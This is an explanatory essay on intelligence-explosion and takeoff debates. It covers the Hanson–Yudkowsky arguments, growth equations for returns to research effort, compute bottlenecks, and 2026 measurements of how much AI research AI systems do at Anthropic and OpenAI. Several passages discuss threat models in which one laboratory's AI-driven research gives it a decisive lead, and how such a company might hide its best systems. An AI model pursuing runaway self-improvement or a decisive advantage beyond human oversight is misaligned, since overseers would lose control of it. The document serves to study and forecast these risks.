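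Hanson predicted that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread between projects. Most leading language models now use versions of one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text, whoever discovers it. The barrier Yudkowsky expected to copying between projects therefore hardly exists for methods.

The record is more mixed for what a model has learned. Researchers can combine two models by averaging their weights, but this generally works only if the models share a starting point and part of their training. Developers usually train a new model from scratch instead of transferring knowledge from an old one. So Yudkowsky was partly right that separately trained systems would not have interchangeable thoughts. But developers can easily get around this by having a strong model write examples and training a weaker one on them. This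 passes on some of the strong model's abilities without anyone understanding how either model represents a concept such as an apple.

In Hanson's scenario, as Yudkowsky described it, many specialised AI systems would trade with each other, and only the whole collection would match human ability. Yudkowsky thought that an AI system able to replace a human biologist could learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can probably make light bulbs. General-purpose language models fit his view much better than Hanson's. But developers built them largely by enlarging a fairly simple design and giving it more data, which is not how he expected such systems to come about.

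Whether AI progress looks smooth depends on what you measure. Language models from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mostly stayed on an existing trend in perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. But in a comment on the debate, quoted by Alexander, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that nobody could have predicted from that score which abilities would appear at which point. A model can be nearly useless at one score and very useful at a slightly better one. Christiano replied to this sort of argument by offering to predict gradual change in things people care about directly, such as the money customers pay for AI or the jobs it does.

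In December 2008 Yudkowsky described an AI system that could do many tasks well but couldn't handle its own redesign, and that might already use huge amounts of hardware. Its developers would push it smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said that if it happened, it "would count as a hit against me to some degree". Language models have improved in much this way. He also said that such a system shouldn't keep improving smoothly past the cleverest humans without an intelligence explosion. Whether that has held up depends on how much of the progress now comes from the AI systems themselves.

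Christiano expected AI to attract enormous investment and earn a lot of money before it became superintelligent, and so far it has. OpenAI alone now takes in billions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky mostly declined to make confident predictions about this period, so this evidence supports Christiano more than it counts against Yudkowsky.

Their one formal bet was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Yudkowsky thought an early AI win was somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Two AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, and commenters later credited Yudkowsky with the win, although Alexander had described the bet as covering wins "before 2025". Either way, the two had disagreed only slightly about the odds, and progress in mathematics can be faster than expected without being sudden in Yudkowsky's sense.

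One detailed scoring of the 2008 debate put Hanson a little ahead overall, mainly on the questions of computing power and copying. Some readers of the same posts thought Yudkowsky's arguments had held up better, and others thought both men had been too vague to score. An overall score also hides that Yudkowsky better predicted what kind of AI would work, while Hanson better predicted how the industry around it would behave. Whether one project wins depends more on the industry.

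### How far ahead is the leader in 2026?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have public models near the front, and no developer has a commanding lead. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones.

These are the small gaps Hanson expected, in a field where methods leak and several rich companies are working on the same thing. Christiano gave a similar explanation for AlphaGo, the program that suddenly overtook all earlier Go programs in the mid-2010s. He thought too few people had been investing in computer Go to fill in the intermediate steps, and that such jumps would be rarer once AI attracted trillions of dollars.

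But a small lead could matter much more when AI systems do the research. Suppose one laboratory is four months ahead of another, and its research goes ten times as fast once its systems take over. By the time the second laboratory reaches that stage four months later, the first has made 40 months' worth of progress at the old rate. The second then speeds up too and remains four months behind by the calendar, but the gap between their systems is ten times as large as before.

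Whether a four-month lead gives the leader a decisive advantage depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts six weeks, the first laboratory will finish before the second begins, but if it lasts three years, both will be going through it at the same time for nearly the whole period. The leads of 2026 therefore can't settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

The lead might also change during takeoff. If AI takes over research gradually, as Christiano expects, rivals will have their own slightly worse research systems, or will be able to buy them, and the first laboratory will never have the tenfold advantage to itself. But a company that thinks it is close to a decisive lead has good reason to stop selling its best system and publishing its methods. Leading laboratories already have stronger models than those they have released, so comparisons between public models may understate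 the gap. UberTool also planned to keep its best tools in-house. Engelbart's team could not make such a plan work, but its tools could not do the research themselves.

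## Do diminishing returns or scarce computing power stop the feedback loop?

A company's lead can grow during takeoff only if the feedback loop keeps going, and critics have long argued that it would soon run down. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, made this case in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He traced the idea of an intelligence explosion to "a profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of how self-improving systems behave. Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves, but in the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he argued that no system exists in isolation, so when you improve one part, "suddenly another part of the system becomes a bottleneck".

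Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a simple case in which training an AI model involves two necessary processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Even if the second process no longer needs any computing power, training still needs half as much as before. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, which they call a growth spurt.

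The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compared research to fishing in a deep pond. The fish in shallow water are easy to catch, but the ones that remain are deeper and warier, so each takes longer. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug company research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at their usual pace between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry greatly increased its research to make up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* quotes Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who called this kind of effect a "complexity brake".

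Thorstad also thinks that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has a lot to prove. Showing that AI is improving quickly now isn't enough, because fast growth often levels off. World population had been growing faster and faster when a well-known model in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. There are now a little over eight billion people, and forecasters expect the number to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

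These are good reasons to doubt that growth will continue indefinitely, but they don't show whether the feedback loop would slow down from the start. In Thorstad's examples, research got harder while the researchers stayed human. If AI systems do the research, every improvement also gives the project more or faster researchers. The loop would slow down if the research force didn't grow quickly enough to make up for the harder problems.

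### Writing the objection as an equation

Economists already had a model of this. In 1995 Charles Jones published a theory of economic growth in which new ideas get harder to find. Ord gives its central equation as:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is how productive each of them is. Jones set the exponent λ (lambda) at 1 or less because researchers who work at the same time sometimes duplicate work or get in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to move twice as fast.

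The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once technology is four times as good, the same number of researchers can improve it at only half the percentage rate. With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, percentage growth keeps slowing. Jones argued that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because the population had grown exponentially too.

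Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let *A* stand for the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research work they do with each unit of compute. If *C* is the compute that runs these AI researchers, the research force is:

*L* = *CA*

When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

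d*A*/d*t* = *δC*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Improving software enlarges the research force, which speeds up research in proportion to *A*<sup>λ</sup>, but it also uses up easy ideas, which slows research in proportion to *A*<sup>β</sup>. If compute stays the same, the percentage growth rate of efficiency is therefore proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. When λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. When they are equal, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. When λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the one before, but the doublings never stop.

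The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling takes one year.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 81% | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 123% | 30 years |

The first row assumes no duplicated effort and no increase in difficulty, and each wait is half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's argument. In the second row, ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad says, but progress still accelerates. Thorstad's conclusion holds in the last row.

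Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion of labour, since *A* measures how efficiently AI researchers run, not how intelligent they are. The equation relies on the strong assumption that more researchers are equivalent to better ones. But it also leaves out the possibility that AI systems could work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How large are the returns to research effort?

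Since the outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β, researchers often combine them into the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Many papers call the ratio *r*, but Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, and some economists use it for the price of compute. The ratio and Ord's exponent are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, for example, the returns to research effort are 2, but Ord's exponent is 1.2.

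Estimating the ratio from history does not require knowing λ and β separately. If a field progresses at a steady percentage rate, its research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The ratio is then the number of times the technology doubled for each doubling of research effort.

In Thorstad's chip example, this ratio is about 5 if chip performance doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014. Performance would then have doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. These returns are far above the threshold, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Some of the research effort was spending on equipment, so the returns to labour alone would be lower. Chip designers also had to wait for factories, which the ratio ignores. Still, Thorstad's figures show only that β is above zero, and an intelligence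 explosion doesn't require it to be zero.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared improvements in AI software with growth in research labour in three subfields. They measured labour by counting the different people who had published papers in each subfield. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimates were about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision.

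The estimates are very uncertain. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so even its lower end is just above the threshold. The interval for computer vision runs from 0.73 to 2.09, and the third from 0.38 to 2.71. Both extend below the threshold, so they are compatible with progress that slows down.

Counting authors is also a crude way to measure labour. A narrow count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose discoveries AI researchers use, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Either mistake matters if the two groups grew at different rates. Researchers also had more compute every year, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from larger experiments. That would make the estimates too high for a period when AI systems have a fixed supply of chips. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training,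 which would make them too low.

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate if the central estimates were right. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They assumed the first doubling would take four and a half months, roughly in line with the current pace at which better software reduces the compute needed for training. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

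This calculation starts after AI has taken over all the research, and assumes that neither compute nor anything else limits progress. If we continue the same arithmetic, infinitely many more doublings fit into the following two months, so the equation must fail somewhere. The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it would mean that doubling the researchers multiplies their output by more than two and a half. Jones's λ can't be above 1, since duplicated effort makes larger groups of researchers less productive per person. Growth in compute may explain the high value by making researchers look more productive than they were.

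Most estimates use the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an automated research force depends on the compute needed to run one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, came closer to measuring what the equation requires, mainly by using evidence on how quickly the cost of running models falls for a given score on a science test. Combining this with other estimates, he estimated that efficiency grew about 2.5 times a year, while the number of staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4 times. This gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52.

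Tadepalli also dropped the assumption that AI can do every research task. In his model, AI does some tasks and people do the rest, and more of one kind of work can't easily make up for a shortage of another. Improving efficiency alone can't sustain the loop, because the human tasks soon limit progress. Teaching AI to do more tasks can't sustain it alone either, because the same chips then have to cover more work. The returns for efficiency and for the range of tasks AI can do must therefore each exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimate for the second is 3.45, so efficiency seems more likely to fall short.

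When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He points out that this isn't a 49 percent chance of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is thin and mostly old. Learning the true rate of efficiency improvement would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the conditions hold, more than everything else in the calculation combined.

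### Can extra researchers make up for scarce chips?

Most of these calculations assume that AI workers can do research just by thinking. But AI researchers also test ideas by training models, which uses a lot of chips. A laboratory that suddenly gained a million automated researchers would still have the same number of chips, and it would need some of them to run the researchers as well as their experiments.

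Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how far research labour can replace experimental compute. More researchers might save compute by designing better experiments and dropping bad ideas before testing them. But every promising idea might still need a test that uses a lot of compute, however carefully people had thought about it.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily compute and employees can replace each other. Suppose wages double compared with the price of compute. If σ is 2, companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee. If σ is zero, they keep the same amount per employee, as a bus company keeps one driver per bus.

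When σ is above 1, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, as before. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps useful research effort, however many researchers there are. Progress can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that discoveries make the next ones easier. Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is fairly implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

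They estimated σ from the history of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute fell sharply compared with wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

But the largest models were also growing, and a test on a small model may be a poor guide to a huge one. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments got more expensive even though compute got cheaper. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

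We can't tell from Whitfill and Wu's data which of these results is right. They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and their staff figures included people who did no research. They also had no record of how much compute the companies used for research, so they took a report that OpenAI used a third as much for research as for training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant. But the second version was meant to measure the effect of the number of large experiments, and assuming a constant ratio means that this number never changes. According to a later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest went to experiments.

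The answer may also change as AI improves. If researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from one a thousandth of the size, as they already do to some extent, they can run a thousand times as many useful tests with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second result assumes that AI systems would be no better than people at such predictions, but an automated research force would have a strong reason to become better at them. More efficient training software wouldn't solve the problem by itself. It reduces the computing power an experiment needs, but developers can also use it to train a more powerful model, which then needs more demanding experiments.

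Compute could also hold progress back by limiting the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many of the best algorithms of recent years help large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, the available training compute would cap those gains. A company with a fixed number of chips would improve quickly until it reached the cap, after which further discoveries would not help. However, researchers may have found methods that suit huge models because they expected to have more chips every year. With no new chips coming, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on small runs.

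Compute won't stay fixed. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which are used to train better AI. This loop already operates, but it depends on factories, power stations and customers, so it is slower than improving software. It could keep progress accelerating over several years more easily than over several weeks.

### How much must each improvement help?

Cunningham and colleagues asked how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research, and how much that research then improves AI. They did this without first deciding how researchers and compute combine. If one step of progress leads to more than one further step, progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

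One estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to measure ability. Leading companies' research effort and the efficiency of their algorithms had both been growing about threefold a year, so a 15 percent increase in effort should eventually make algorithms about 15 percent more efficient. Past results suggest that this efficiency gain raises a model's score by about one point. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

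They roughly estimate that each point actually raised productivity by 9 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the spring of 2026, and its engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by the end of that period. Gains of 15 percent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Engineers probably overestimated the benefit, and they do only part of the work, so the true figure may be lower than 9 percent. But it is an average over more than a year, and each new point has probably helped more than the last, so even if the loop was too weak on average, it could already have been much stronger by the end.

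They also cite a study by METR that supports the fishing argument. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human programmers had already worked hard to improve. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but gained very little more after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1 percent. The agents' results come from one run on one task, so they don't show how a better model would do, but they suggest that we can't treat more AI labour as a simple replacement for more human labour.

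### Why progress can't become infinite in fixed steps

Training time could slow the loop even if chips and ideas were plentiful. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names training time and fixed compute as the two main obstacles, but concludes that workarounds might overcome both. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can improve a finished model in the meantime, but nobody knows how far that can replace training a new one.

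The growth equations above ignore this delay. They treat progress as continuous, so every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Ord shows that this greatly changes the mathematics. Suppose *A* starts at 2 and grows at a rate equal to *A*<sup>2</sup>. In the continuous version, it reaches 4 after 0.25 time units, 10 after 0.4 and 100 after 0.49, and becomes infinite at 0.5.

Now suppose that improvements arrive only at the end of each round, and every round lasts one unit. In the first round the system adds 2<sup>2</sup> to its starting level of 2, which brings it to 6. It then adds 6<sup>2</sup> to reach 42, and 42<sup>2</sup> to reach 1,806. The continuous version reaches infinity before the first round ends. The stepped version is still finite after a million rounds, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

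This is still very fast growth. The fourth round takes *A* past three million, so if each round lasted three months, *A* would grow more than a millionfold in a year. Nobody has shown that AI would follow this formula. But if it did, it would make little difference to people living through that year that the curve had no vertical asymptote, a point in time at which it becomes infinite.

To reach infinity by a definite date, the system must complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total time finite. Halving it every round, as in Solomonoff's series, is quick enough. Rounds lasting 1 unit, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. The first thousand take about seven and a half units, but the total grows without limit, so the system never completes infinitely many rounds by any date. Ord proves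 that a vertical asymptote requires both that the total length of all the rounds is finite and that the improvements add up without limit.

The doubling time can therefore be misleading. In the example with fixed rounds, *A* goes from 2 to 6 in the first round, doubling about every 0.63 units. By the third round it doubles about every 0.18 units, and the doubling time keeps falling towards zero. An observer might think that an infinite explosion was near, even though each round still takes the same time.

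Since Ord doubts that generation times can shrink that far, he thinks an explosion would more likely go through phases. The growth rate rises while AI takes over from human researchers, then holds steady once generation times can't get any shorter. Later, growth levels off, perhaps because the hardware or the training data can't support anything better. The equations that reach infinity might describe the rising phase well, even though they are wrong about how it ends.

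This also limits what we could learn by watching an explosion begin. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, the measure would increase about 300 times in a year but never reach infinity. We can't tell from a few months of growth whether the rate will keep rising, and small errors matter most when the returns to research effort are close to 1, as in Tadepalli's estimate. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for a model's main training and the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that follows it.

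## Has a sudden takeoff begun?

AI systems now do a large share of the research at the companies that build them, and Anthropic seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. No company has reported a system that builds its own successor without people. The early writers gave dates for some of their predictions, so we can check those before turning to the measurements.

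### The dated forecasts

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't arrive before 2005, and four years of his window remain. AI systems already outperform people at some kinds of work, but a superintelligence would have to do so in practically every field. Chan and colleagues point out that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to complete.

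In 1998 Bostrom made separate forecasts for hardware and software. His lower estimate of the brain's processing power, 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images. Bostrom got the upper estimate, about 10<sup>17</sup>, by multiplying the number of neurons by the connections on each one, the signals per second and the information in each signal. He expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

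Both hardware forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005, and IBM's Summit passed the upper one in 2018.

Bostrom's software forecast failed. His "wild guess" was that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to imitate it. He doubted that backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting a neural network's weights after a mistake, would be enough. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". It also needed someone to supply the right answer for every output, and he couldn't see where those answers would come from outside a few specialised tasks.

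Backpropagation turned out to scale extremely well. AlexNet used it in 2012, the year by which Bostrom had expected neuroscience to provide something better. Language models also solved the problem of finding right answers to train on, because in any passage of text the right answer is the next word. AI therefore advanced through a method Bostrom knew about and had mostly dismissed, with little help from new discoveries about the brain.

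He had introduced the 1998 paper as a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. In a note added in 2008, he explained that one could also make a case against it, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent. Whether or not superintelligence arrives by then, the outcome would not show that this cautious estimate was wrong.

### How much AI research does AI do?

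Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May. Before the company introduced its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counted lines of code, and said that gaps in its records probably made the figure too low.

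The typical Anthropic engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this "almost certainly" overstated the gain in productivity. A model may write more lines than a person would for the same job, and writing code is only part of the work. If an engineer spent half the week coding and that half became eight times as fast, the whole week's work would go only about 1.8 times as fast. In a more careful calculation, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could do, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

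A second Anthropic report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), came closer to measuring research. It proposed that companies track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their compute. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company used "leads" for the most independent kind of work. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, and give its share as 1 percent in March and 26 percent in August.

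That is a very fast rise, but Anthropic both defined the category and did the counting. A quarter of the work could also amount to less than a quarter of the progress if people kept the tasks that mattered most.

OpenAI published its own report, *Research acceleration*, the same month. Chan and colleagues cite it, together with two outside tests, as evidence that the best AI systems can complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. The figure shows how heavily OpenAI had begun to rely on these models, but not how much they achieved.

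Anthropic has also tested how well its models do particular parts of research. In one test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends a lot on how inefficient the original code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number 52.

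In another test, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined working time, for about $18,000, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

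Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked each one for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 percent of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. The models were useful for catching mistakes but far from able to replace a good researcher's judgment.

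METR's time horizon is the best-known measure from outside the companies. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours, which is 180 times as long, or one doubling every 3.2 months. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, but couldn't say how much longer because METR had almost run out of harder tasks. Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend to predict that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects lasting months.

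### Has AI progress sped up?

More automation need not mean faster progress. Researchers could write eight times as much code and still wait for the same experiments to finish.

Asking people how much AI helps them is the easiest way to measure its effect, but it is unreliable. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the typical respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and three times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI was helping them. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came from a poll of 130 people in March 2026, and the company thought that figure was somewhat too high.

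Such answers are also hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic estimated that individual gains would have to be roughly ten times larger than those it observed to double the overall speed of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, guessing that progress would double if everyone did the same work about five times as fast. On that estimate, the fourfold gain that staff reported would be most of the gain needed to double progress.

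In the autumn of 2026 METR tried to measure the change in speed directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test results, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that they used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, Anthropic would have needed about two years to make the progress it made in one.

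METR's answer depends on how it analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The scores also come from tasks with clear right answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that we don't know how far the result applies to more complicated work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

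The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it took no payment from Anthropic.

Anthropic also told the public something slightly different from what it told METR. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the company's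 July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

A doubling in speed can also happen without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dated the change to April 2024, about when companies began putting more effort into reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering. METR's comparison starts around the same time, so the speed-up METR found at Anthropic was in addition to that earlier one.

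Even if AI caused most of the recent change, progress may have sped up once and might stay at the new speed. An intelligence explosion would require progress to keep accelerating as the models improve. METR's assessment compares only two periods, so we need at least one more to tell these possibilities apart. If progress stayed at twice its earlier speed, ten years of progress would still take five, which is far from a sudden takeoff.

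### What AI researchers think

AI researchers were taking the feedback loop seriously before most of these figures existed. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what could stop it and how to respond.

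Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, which they often expected to be harder for AI. Anthropic's later test of next steps also suggests that judgment is the harder part.

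Each group had an explanation for the other's views. Some company researchers thought academics hadn't seen how fast things were moving, and one academic said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies.

The interviews don't show what most AI researchers believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom didn't take part, and found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. Some of the views may also be out of date. One company researcher suggested watching for when AI could do 40-hour tasks, which he thought might take another five doublings. By the following summer, Mythos Preview had reached 16 hours, less than two doublings short of 40.

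More recently, Chan and colleagues concluded that the productivity gains from automation hadn't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. The 22 signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the university researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

This judgment isn't independent evidence, because it rests on Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself. The signatories add their agreement that the estimate is worth taking seriously. Even a self-sustaining loop wouldn't guarantee a sudden takeoff, since the acceleration might not last long.

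### The case that nothing of the kind has happened

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued at the end of November 2025 that there had been "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. He said that every experiment in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had made every major advance in AI design since 2023. He thought that talk of superintelligence distracted the public from the power of a few large companies.

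He was right that nobody had shown an AI system improving itself for long without human help, and that is still true a year later. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Even in its safety experiment, people decided what the agents should work on and how to score them.

His evidence that progress wasn't accelerating is much weaker. He presents the smooth line in one graph as the observed record, but he calculated it from the growth of training compute, using a formula that converts compute into expected performance. As long as compute grew steadily, the line would have been smooth however the models performed. Epoch AI's scores, which come from tests, show a marked acceleration in 2024.

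He also argued that returns were diminishing, because annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. But the best models were already answering about nine in ten questions correctly, so they couldn't have gained another 16 points however much they improved.

Research on ordinary programmers gives a better reason for doubt. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match. People still had to decide what to build, check it and persuade someone to use it. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

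Unlike selling software, AI research isn't slowed by having to find customers, because a faster training program can be valuable even if only one company uses it. But researchers still have to choose and check their experiments. The gap between activity and releases is therefore a good reason to ignore the eightfold increase in code as a measure of progress, though not to ignore METR's results, which measure how good the finished models are.

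### How accurate was AI 2027?

One of El Louadi's main targets was *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues. It describes, month by month, a feedback loop in which a leading American company automates its coding in early 2027, then the rest of its research, and has a superintelligence by the end of the year.

In early 2026 the scenario's authors graded its predictions for 2025. They found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most predictions without numbers were on schedule. At 65 percent of the pace, the automated coder due in March 2027 would arrive about a year later.

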